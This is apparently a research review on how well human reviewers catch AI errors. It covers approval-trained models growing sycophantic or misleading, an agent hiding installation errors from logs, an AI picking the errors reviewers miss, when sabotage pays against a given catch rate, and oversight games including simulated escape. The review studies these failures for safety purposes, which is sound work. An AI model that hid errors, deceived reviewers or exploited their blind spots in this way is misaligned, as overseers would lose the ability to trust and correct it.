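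Checking also takes more work when errors are unpredictable, because a reviewer who can't guess where the AI will fail has to check everything. This is why Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at all of them.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that participants' ratings of an AI that missed people in images depended on whether the misses were plausible. This suggests that people judge an AI's mistakes by human standards. But the study measured opinions of the AI, which don't show whether people would have spotted a strange mistake during a routine check.

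Strange mistakes might even be easier to catch if someone reads the relevant passage. Most of the emergency physicians deleted the splint and dressing that an AI draft had invented, a mistake a human colleague would seldom make. A proper test would plant errors typical of people and errors typical of AI in the same documents, matched for how easily a reader can recognise them once someone points them out. If reviewers caught fewer of the AI-like errors, and the gap shrank after they studied examples, that would be good evidence that they miss such errors because they don't look for them.

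## What happens to human checking when an AI is trained to win approval?

Training an AI on human approval can lower the share of its errors that people catch, even if they check as carefully as before. The training rewards whatever people accept, including errors they miss. This can happen without bad intent from anyone, unlike when an AI picks its errors on purpose. The effect follows from simple arithmetic, but the best-known evidence from real reviewers is a 2024 experiment whose training set-up had serious faults.

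### How selection lowers the catch rate

Suppose an AI's outputs contain 100 errors, 50 of type A and 50 of type B. Validators catch 90% of the type A errors and 20% of the type B errors, so they catch 45 + 10 = 55 of the 100. They approve the other 45, of which 5 are type A and 40 are type B.

Developers then train the AI on these verdicts, and each type's share of the errors shifts to match its share of the errors the validators approved. Type B now makes up 40 of every 45 errors, so the same validators, working exactly as before, catch only 28% of them.

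| | Type A share | Type B share | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| After one round | 11% | 89% | 28% |
| After two rounds | 2% | 98% | 21% |

Fewer errors can get through even when validators catch a smaller share of them. If the AI still makes 100 errors after the first round, validators miss 72 of them instead of 45. But their rejections may also have taught the AI to give more right answers. If it now makes only 45 errors, in the same new mix, validators miss about 33. The AI's work has improved, but anyone who relies on the old catch rate of 55% would expect validators to miss only 20, and would greatly overestimate how well the check works.

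The example is much simpler than real training. It assumes that the AI makes both types of error often enough for training to affect them, that the mix changes in exact proportion to approvals, and that validators don't learn from experience. The catch rate falls in the example only because validators are better at catching one type of error than the other. If they caught 55% of each type, training on their approval would leave the mix unchanged.

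Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. They use a standard idealised model of RLHF, in which training gives each possible answer a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. If a share p of answers has some trait before training, training changes that share by:

p × (1 − p) × (w₁ − w₀) / W

Here w₁ is the average weight of answers with the trait, w₀ is the average weight of answers without it, and W is the average weight of all answers. In the example, the weights are approval rates and the trait is being a type B error, so p is 0.5, w₁ is 0.8, w₀ is 0.1 and W is 0.45. The formula gives an increase of 0.39, which takes type B from 50% to 89% of errors.

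The formula implies that training has little effect on a trait that the AI almost never or almost always shows, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. When training is strong, a few very highly rated answers can make a trait more common even if answers with that trait get lower ratings on average, because weights grow exponentially with reward.

### Telling users what they already believe

Shapira and colleagues apply their formula to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are false. Sycophantic errors should be especially hard to catch, because a person who holds a false belief has little reason to reject an answer that confirms it.

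Human raters seem to reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues on preference data from Anthropic, in which human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to score well on such preferences sometimes made it more agreeable and less truthful. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards often favoured agreement and that this changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

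In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its later explanation that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem, so the thumbs ratings may not be the only cause.

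Human checks did not stop OpenAI from releasing the sycophantic update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched it because of favourable results from a trial with users. Users in the trial rated what they saw, and many people like being agreed with. The case shows that a company can mistake approval for quality, but we can't calculate a catch rate from it, because nobody counted how many false answers users accepted before and after the update.

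### An experiment with real reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how many errors people accepted before and after the models were trained, using two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from QuALITY and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of programming challenges.

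They started with two small models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for the programs, and first trained them to imitate existing answers and solutions. They then trained them further with reinforcement learning, using three different rewards:

- For QuALITY, one reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments.
- A second reward model for QuALITY had learned from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.
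- For programs, the model got a reward if its code passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to use for the programming reward, so they based it on the two easy tests. In a pilot study, their reviewers had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. The test-based rewards correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

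Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge outputs from before and after this training, without telling them which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

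People approved the trained models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose sharply:

| Task | What training rewarded | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Score from a model of judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY | Score from a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
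| APPS | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report the increases in the first and last rows as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. Even 35% may overstate how many wrong outputs reviewers caught, because answering "not sure" about a wrong output counted as catching it.

These miss rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which problems it failed. Each QuALITY question had only two options, so the model chose the same wrong answer both times and only its argument for that answer changed. Training therefore made the same error harder to catch, which is a different effect from the change of mix in the A and B example.

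Reduced effort doesn't seem to explain why people missed more errors. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). Nine of the ten programmers and more than 70% of the readers made more mistakes about the trained models' outputs.

### What made the errors harder to catch

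The QuALITY model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model's arguments could contradict themselves. In one, the model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing, the arguments were more consistent, and their fallacies were subtler. In one example, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of statistics, which convinced the reviewer.

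The programs changed in ways that made the reviewers' usual methods less effective. Reviewers often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind. Its wrong programs also had fewer separate, named parts and a more tangled structure, so reviewers relied more on tests. But many of these programs passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote. For one problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier program passed 58.3%. The reviewer accepted the trained model's program and rejected the earlier one because it failed the first test they tried.

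Much as in the A and B example, training made crashes and failures on simple inputs rarer. These are type A errors, which reviewers catch easily. Most of the remaining faults showed up on inputs that the two training tests didn't cover and the reviewers hadn't tried.

### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their result as one that occurs under ordinary training practices. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the experiment's code and found that, on QuALITY, the reward models were not given the passage that the question was about, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

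The model in training didn't get much of the passage either, because the code cut it from a typical length of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) to a few hundred. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not. A model in this position can learn to be persuasive but not to be right more often. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

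They then repeated the training with one of the two QuALITY rewards, the one based on general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

The missing text may not explain everything. Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and cut the passages again. The model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They also found that the code for the programming experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun that experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on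 programming.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the criticism, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that many companies also cut long texts during training, and that Wen and colleagues withheld the passage to imitate supervisors who have no time to read long sources. The second point reasonably describes some human checking. But their paper did not mention that the passage was missing, and a developer who wanted accurate answers would try to avoid such a set-up.

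The criticism changes what the experiment shows, but people who had the passage still caught far fewer errors after the model was trained against a judge that didn't have it. This is good evidence that training can make errors more convincing when the reward doesn't depend on whether answers are true. However, the experiment provides poor evidence of how much this happens in ordinary training, where a model can often earn more reward by being right.

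Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so nobody knows whether people would catch the remaining errors of their improved model. Its answers were wrong 28% of the time, down from 51%. If the miss rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2% as before, people would have accepted about 20 wrong answers per 100 answers instead of about 24. They would have been slightly better off relying on the model, even though they caught a smaller share of its errors.

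### When reviewers see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that similar problems can arise even if reviewers reason sensibly about everything they see. People often rate work they have seen only part of. For example, a user who gives ChatGPT a thumbs-up usually hasn't read the web pages it consulted.

The theory compares the true value of what an AI does with its apparent value, which is what a reviewer would expect it to be worth after seeing only part of it. If the reviewer's estimate is too high, the difference is the overestimation. If it is too low, the difference is the underestimation. On average, therefore:

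apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a trained AI with the one that would be best for the user:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the trained AI has more overestimation and a higher apparent value. It looks better partly because reviewers overrate it more.
- *Overjustification* means that the trained AI has less underestimation but a lower true value. It gives up some real value to make sure that reviewers don't underrate it.

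RLHF that ignores what reviewers can't see pushes an AI towards the highest apparent value. Suppose the trained AI reaches that value but the best AI doesn't. Lang and colleagues prove that the trained AI must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that the same actions and events always look the same to the reviewer. This follows from the equation, because the trained AI has a higher apparent value than the best one but a lower true value, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

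In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the reviewer reads. The following numbers are invented for illustration. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, a failure the agent reports is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance the agent never tried (worth 0) and a 20% chance it hid a failure. The reviewer therefore values such a log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

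| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

Reporting errors is best for the user, but training on the reviewer's ratings favours hiding them, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. This happens even though the reviewer reasons correctly and may well be right that most agents with an empty log never tried. Training stops favouring hidden errors only if the reviewer is more than 80% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure, because a hidden failure then looks worse than a reported one.

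More suspicion does not always help. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the ordinary log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, but the agent can print a long log that proves it, which the user would rather not read. If the reviewer suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, training favours the long log, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

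Lang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with simulated agents and reviewers, not with people. The theorem doesn't predict the size of either failure or how often real training meets its conditions. It assumes that reviewers are more consistent than real ones, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. They note that the gap between true and apparent value would vanish if reviewers knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly. In the installation example, a reviewer who knew that the agent always hides errors would read an empty log as a failure.

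### Errors in AI research

Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure to affect AI agents that do research on AI safety. Training on human feedback makes such an agent's work look correct to human judges. Where their judgement is systematically flawed, the remaining errors will be the kind people miss. A later human review then adds little, because the reviewers tend to miss the same errors as the people whose feedback trained the agent.

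The problem could grow as agents take over more of the work. People currently choose most of the measures they use to judge whether a safety technique works. If agents start to propose these measures, reviewers could approve one with a subtle flaw, and every later project that tries to score well on it would inherit the flaw. Agents trained against the same reward model would also tend to make the same errors, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

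Human researchers also write for approval, since they need reviewers to accept their papers. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that AI research is optimised for approval more heavily. This is plausible for an agent trained on many human verdicts, but less so for one trained mostly on tasks that software can score. The latter may still learn to exploit weak tests, but that does not make its errors especially likely to be ones that people overlook.

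Their argument about research agents is a projection. The false proofs and oversold results they cite show that current models make errors. They don't show that training on approval caused those errors or that reviewers now catch a smaller share of them. To test the projection, researchers would need to train agents on reviewers' verdicts and then count the errors that new reviewers catch in the agents' papers. Ideally, they would also measure the total number of errors, since training might reduce that too.

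### Can better feedback prevent this?

If training on flawed verdicts causes the problem, training on better ones should reduce it. In the A and B example, suppose validators learn, before the AI's training starts, to catch 60% of type B errors instead of 20%. Their overall catch rate is then 75%, and one round of training lowers it only to 66%.

Wen and colleagues tested the extreme case by training their models on the true answers. The QuALITY model was rewarded only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing all of a problem's tests (34 on average). Both models became more accurate, and the miss rate rose much less than it had before. The programming results are especially informative because both rewards came from automatic tests. Training on the two simplest tests made wrong programs more convincing, while training on the full set produced more correct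 programs, and reviewers' confidence was better calibrated.

Automatic tests help if they cover the errors that people overlook, but a test that checks only what a hurried reviewer would check misses the same errors. Shapira and colleagues distinguish rewards based on software checks from rewards learned from people's preferences. If software checks a proof or a program and still rewards the wrong thing, the check was badly specified, and someone can try to correct it. A reward learned from people's preferences can be biased even when the learning works perfectly, because the preferences themselves are biased.

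When no full test exists, developers can try to correct for a known bias. Shapira and colleagues derive an agreement penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible. Lang and colleagues built into the training process what their simulated reviewers couldn't see and what they believed about it. This led to the best behaviour in three of four test cases, compared with none for ordinary RLHF. They attribute one of the three to luck. In the remaining case, the reviewers' choices contained too little information to determine what they wanted. With real people, developers would also have to find out what each reviewer believes about the parts that reviewer can't see.

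Other proposals aim to improve the feedback itself. *RLHS* (2025) uses simulated hindsight, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate, though with feedback from AI models instead of people. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many cheap ratings based on part of the work with a few expensive ratings by people who have seen all of it.

Software that detects misleading outputs could also help, but a method that works on deliberately planted deception may fail on a model trained to win approval. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly recognised flawed code from a model that researchers had trained to write such code on cue. It did little better than guessing on programs from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained to win approval.

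## What if the AI chooses the errors people are least likely to catch?

A reviewer who catches 94% of an AI's errors may catch hardly any if the AI picks its errors to get past that reviewer. The 94% is an average over the errors the AI happened to make when the reviewer was tested. An AI that selects its errors can produce a completely different mix, so the average is a poor guide to how well the reviewer will do against it.

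An AI "chooses" its errors, in the sense used here, if its output depends on its estimate of how likely people are to catch them. It doesn't need intentions like a person's to do this. Training on human approval also shifts errors towards those people miss, but gradually and only as a side effect.

### The worst-case catch rate

Suppose someone sorts the AI's errors into n types. Let p₁ be the share of errors that belong to type 1 and d₁ the share of type 1 errors that reviewers catch, and so on for the other types. With a fixed mix of errors, the overall catch rate is:

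catch rate = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + … + pₙ × dₙ

This is a weighted average, so it can't fall below the smallest d. In the worst case, the catch rate equals the smallest d, because an AI that knows every d and can choose its errors freely will make only the type people catch least often.

Reviewers' average detection rate can be much higher than their worst-case rate. Suppose they catch 95% of a type that makes up 99% of errors, and 5% of a type that makes up the remaining 1%. They would catch 94% of errors on average, but just 5% if the AI made only the second type. A test might not reveal this weakness, because in a sample of 500 errors with this mix, reviewers would miss about 30, and only about five of those would be of the second type.

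In the example where people caught 90% of type A errors and 20% of type B errors, the worst case is a 20% catch rate. Training moved the catch rate towards 20% round by round, and only because type B errors were already common. An AI that chooses its errors could immediately switch to a rare type. Better reviewing also doesn't help much if people still miss most type B errors. If reviewers learned to catch every type A error, the average catch rate would rise from 55% to 60%, but the worst case would stay at 20%.

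In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues raise a related concern about AI models that learn from weaker models. The stronger model can be confidently wrong in the weaker one's blind spots, and overall accuracy is not enough to understand these failures.

Even a careful measurement gives only an upper limit on the worst-case catch rate. Researchers can measure catch rates only for the types of error they have thought of, and an AI might find a type they missed. Some errors within each type are also harder to spot than others.

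### Why the worst case may not happen

An AI has to know which errors people miss before it can exploit them. In the A and B example, an AI that picked type B only 70% of the time would have 41% of its errors caught. One that mistook type A for the type people miss more often would have 90% caught, well above the average. An AI trained on many human verdicts has had a good opportunity to learn what people overlook, while one trained without them would have to guess more.

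Errors that reviewers usually miss may also be useless to the AI. Reviewers may overlook nearly every wrong middle initial in a long report, but that doesn't help an AI that is trying to leak a company's data. So the catch rate that matters is the lowest one among errors that would serve the AI's purpose. This makes reviewing more manageable, because reviewers can concentrate on the errors that could do serious harm.

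The AI may also lose something if people catch it. Let g be what it gains from a bad act that people miss, and c what it loses from one that they catch, both compared with behaving well. If people catch such acts at a rate d, a bad act pays on average only if:

(1 − d) × g > d × c

| Catch rate (d) | A bad act pays only if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 1/19 of the cost |
| 20% | 1/4 of the cost |
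| 50% | the cost |
| 90% | 9 times the cost |
| 99% | 99 times the cost |

A fairly low catch rate can therefore deter an AI that has a lot to lose. At a 20% catch rate, what the AI gains if it isn't caught still has to exceed a quarter of what it would lose if caught. Improvements make the biggest difference when the catch rate is already high, since raising it from 90% to 99% makes the required gain 11 times as large.

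The same formula implies that an AI won't always choose the error people catch least often, so that error may not be the one people should expect to do the most harm. Suppose the AI loses 1 if it is caught, and gains 1 from an uncaught type B error and 20 from an uncaught type A error. Its expected net gain is 0.6 from the type B error and 1.1 from the type A error, even though people catch type A 90% of the time.

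An AI that repeats a bad act is more likely to be caught. If people have an independent 20% chance of catching each act, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. But if they systematically overlook that kind of act, they may miss all ten.

An AI loses nothing by being caught if it ends up no worse off than if it had behaved well. A user who spots a bad answer often just asks again. If the AI can't do a task properly, an honest attempt would fail too. An AI that its developer is about to retire has little to lose from being withdrawn early. And if reviewers mistake sabotage for an honest error, they may correct that output and keep using the AI as before. When c is zero, any gain makes a bad act worthwhile unless the catch rate is 100%. The condition also assumes that the AI's behaviour responds to consequences. Penalties would not deter a system that produces harmful outputs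 regardless of them.

### When an AI argues for a wrong answer

Several experiments have measured how much an AI can lower the chance that people reject a false answer by arguing for it. The researchers chose the false answers, so these experiments can't show whether an AI could find the errors people are least likely to catch.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions, with extra pay for correct answers. Most chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They told quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful, and banned web searches and AI tools.

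| Who tried to persuade the quiz taker | Right answers when arguing for the truth | Right answers when arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Another person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it about 45% of the time, compared with about 30% when they worked alone. A second model, DeepSeek v3, lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8% in a follow-up with partly different questions. Most of this harm would not have shown up in overall accuracy, because Claude argued for the right answer about half of the time. Averaging the two kinds of question gives about 69%, almost the same as for people working alone.

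In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how an adviser's record affects people's trust in it. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. For the first four, the researchers made the AI argue for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. They told students the correct answer after each discussion, but didn't let them use outside sources. On the fifth question, the AI always argued against the student's original answer, even when that answer was right.

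Students switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question 79% of the time, about as often when it was false (82%) as when it was true (76%). The difference was not statistically significant. Among students whose adviser had been right all four times before, 96% accepted a false answer. Even an adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded 61%. These numbers are unusually high because the researchers picked a fifth question that each student had felt unsure about. They estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

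In this research, when people learned the correct answers, they followed a consistently right AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Reviewers of AI work often don't find out whether their verdicts were correct, so the results without feedback are probably more relevant to them.

An explanation can make an AI's false verdict more convincing. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 Americans to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could revise their rating. A false verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines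 by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less convincing when they didn't logically support the verdict, so people did notice some bad reasoning. But people who did better on a test of careful thinking were not significantly harder to mislead. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. The study measured only how much people thought they knew, so it doesn't show that real expertise makes people easier to fool. The explanations came from GPT-3, now a very old model, though the researchers selected its better ones.

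None of these three experiments had people check the AI's claims against sources. Liu and colleagues banned this, as did Jones and colleagues, and Danry and colleagues' task had no step for it. People who can look up facts should do better, as they did in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, but they can still miss errors because of the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues studied.

### Can experts out-argue an AI?

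Even a skilled person might not win an argument against a misleading AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models and people tried to change the minds of 6,923 listeners in total. In the first, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI models moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

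About eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not significantly improve the debaters' results. But the debaters matched the AI when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and to messages of about 50 words, down from almost 300. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

A reviewer can't check 37 claims in the 15 minutes an AI takes to make them. The listeners were also very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Slower and shorter messages might therefore protect reviewers, but the experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which one mattered.

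The study doesn't provide a catch rate, because policy opinions have no ground truth and nobody asked the listeners to check the AI's work. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which made looking up a claim less convenient. The AI influenced behavior as well as survey answers. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, it raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. The effect on policy opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that decline comes too late for a reviewer who makes a decision straight after reading the AI's argument.

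### What an AI loses when people notice

The quiz experiment gives a rough estimate of how much influence an AI loses when people catch it arguing for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues looked at people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterward, people followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The rate fell from 67.0% to 57.4% for DeepSeek and hardly changed for human persuaders.

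The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and people who recognize a false argument may know more than others. But knowledgeable people should also have resisted human persuaders, so the drop probably reflects lost trust in the AI.

A loss of 12 percentage points matters more the longer people keep using the AI. Suppose an AI values each later answer it influences as much as the present one. With five questions left, being caught loses it about 0.6 later answers, so arguing for false answers benefits it if people catch fewer than 62% of them. With 20 questions left, it loses about 2.4 answers and the threshold falls to 29%. Quiz takers rejected about 55% of Claude's false answers, so at that rate false arguments would benefit the AI with five questions left but not with 20.

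People also find it hard to tell a deceptive AI from a mistaken one. After the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had dealt with the consistently wrong adviser thought it almost as likely that its errors were accidental as that someone had told it to mislead them (average ratings of 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). An organisation might withdraw an AI that sabotages its work but only correct one that makes mistakes. If it can't tell the two apart, a sabotaging AI is less likely to be withdrawn when its errors are found.

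### When the overseer is weaker than the AI

There is very little direct evidence on how well people catch an AI that chooses errors they are likely to miss. When an automated alarm flags an AI's behaviour, UK AISI expects that people will have to confirm any response with significant downsides. But it says researchers still need to test how well people audit AI systems that may be scheming, and that the auditors may often be unfamiliar with the code they are reviewing.

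The tests with SHADE-Arena logs and with dangerous commands in coding sessions come close to this situation, and people did badly in both. But no AI in either test had chosen its acts after learning what these particular people tended to miss. If one had, they would presumably have caught even fewer.

In the absence of human data, researchers have used language models as both the overseer and the AI being overseen. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how an overseer's success changes as the AI it oversees becomes more capable. The models played four games: finding a hidden saboteur in a group conversation, judging a debate, spotting a deliberate flaw in a program, and stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. Because no people took part, the results don't estimate how well people would do.

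Engels and colleagues rated each model's skill in each game with the Elo system, which chess players use. If E is the overseer's rating and A is the rating of the AI it oversees, the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((A − E) / 400))

An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%. The researchers then compared skill in each game with general ability, measured by the models' Chatbot Arena ratings. They expected skill to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as anyone can.

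They used these results to estimate how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final AI, the best chains had these estimated success rates:

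| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Hidden saboteur | 13.5% |
| Flawed program | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate should be compared with 50%, because a judge who guesses is right half of the time. The estimated success rates were generally even lower for larger gaps.

Greater ability did not always make the models better at deception. More capable models won the programming game more often mainly because they more often wrote flawed programs that worked as intended. Overseers were no more likely to miss the flaws in these programs than those in a weaker model's working programs. The more capable models also did little better at escaping or winning debates. However, the researchers had only instructed the models to play these roles, and a model trained to deceive might behave differently.

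In three of the four games, extra ability helped the overseer more than it helped the AI being overseen. This is encouraging for a developer who can replace an AI overseer with a better one. But human reviewers don't improve with each new generation of models, so without better tools or training they fall further behind the AI they review.

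## Do AI assistants or additional reviewers make human checks more reliable?

AI assistants often make people more accurate overall, but mostly by giving them right answers they would not have found alone. They help much less with noticing when the AI is wrong. In one large 2026 comparison, people with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people without it. Showing people evidence without a verdict has worked better, at least for beginners. Additional reviewers help only to the extent that they miss different errors.

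### Sandwiching

To test whether help works, researchers need questions that have known answers but are too hard for the people they test. In 2021, Cotra proposed a design for this called *sandwiching*, in which the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The experts can do the task and judge the results. The non-experts can't do it reliably, and neither can the AI if they simply ask it, although it has much of the necessary knowledge. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the AI without help from the experts, who only score the results at the end. This imitates the position we would all be in with an AI that had more knowledge than any expert, except that here the experts can check whether the non-experts succeeded.

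Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that they knew might be wrong. Some questions were exam questions on specialised subjects, taken from MMLU. Others were questions about stories, taken from QuALITY, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. The researchers used an existing answer key in place of the experts.

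| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, using the best method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did about 10 percentage points better than the model alone, and much better than people alone. But these results come from only eight people, four for each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one other person per task who, working without help, had done far better than the rest, because sandwiching requires people who can't do the task alone. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which someone overseeing a more knowledgeable AI couldn't do.

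Even when the participants' combined votes reached the highest possible confidence, they were wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% of the time on QuALITY.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the MMLU conversations and suggest that people may have done little to oversee the model, answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. If they had been exposing the model's errors by questioning it, longer conversations should have helped.

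The message counts don't prove this, because people probably also talk longer about harder questions. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no significant difference. The strategy would have helped little there, because people had no time to read the story and so had few answers of their own.

This strategy can beat both the person and the model, but it stops working as models improve. Suppose people think they know the answer to a share k of the questions, and are right about a share h of these. The model is right about a share a of the same questions. On all the others, people accept whatever the model answers, so their gain over the model alone is:

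gain = k × (h − a)

If people think they know 40% of the answers and are right about 95% of these, the gain depends on the model as follows:

| Model's accuracy on the questions people think they know | Gain over the model alone |
|---|---|
| 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 2 points |
| 99% | −1.6 points |

People lower accuracy by overruling a very good model, because it is usually right when they disagree with it. On questions they don't know the answer to, people never catch an error, however good or bad the model is.

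In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each that few could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Without help, people were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Participants then chatted with GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat.

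After the chat, people were right 69% of the time without the arguments and 73% with them, compared with 75% for the model alone. Only the people without the arguments did significantly worse than the model.

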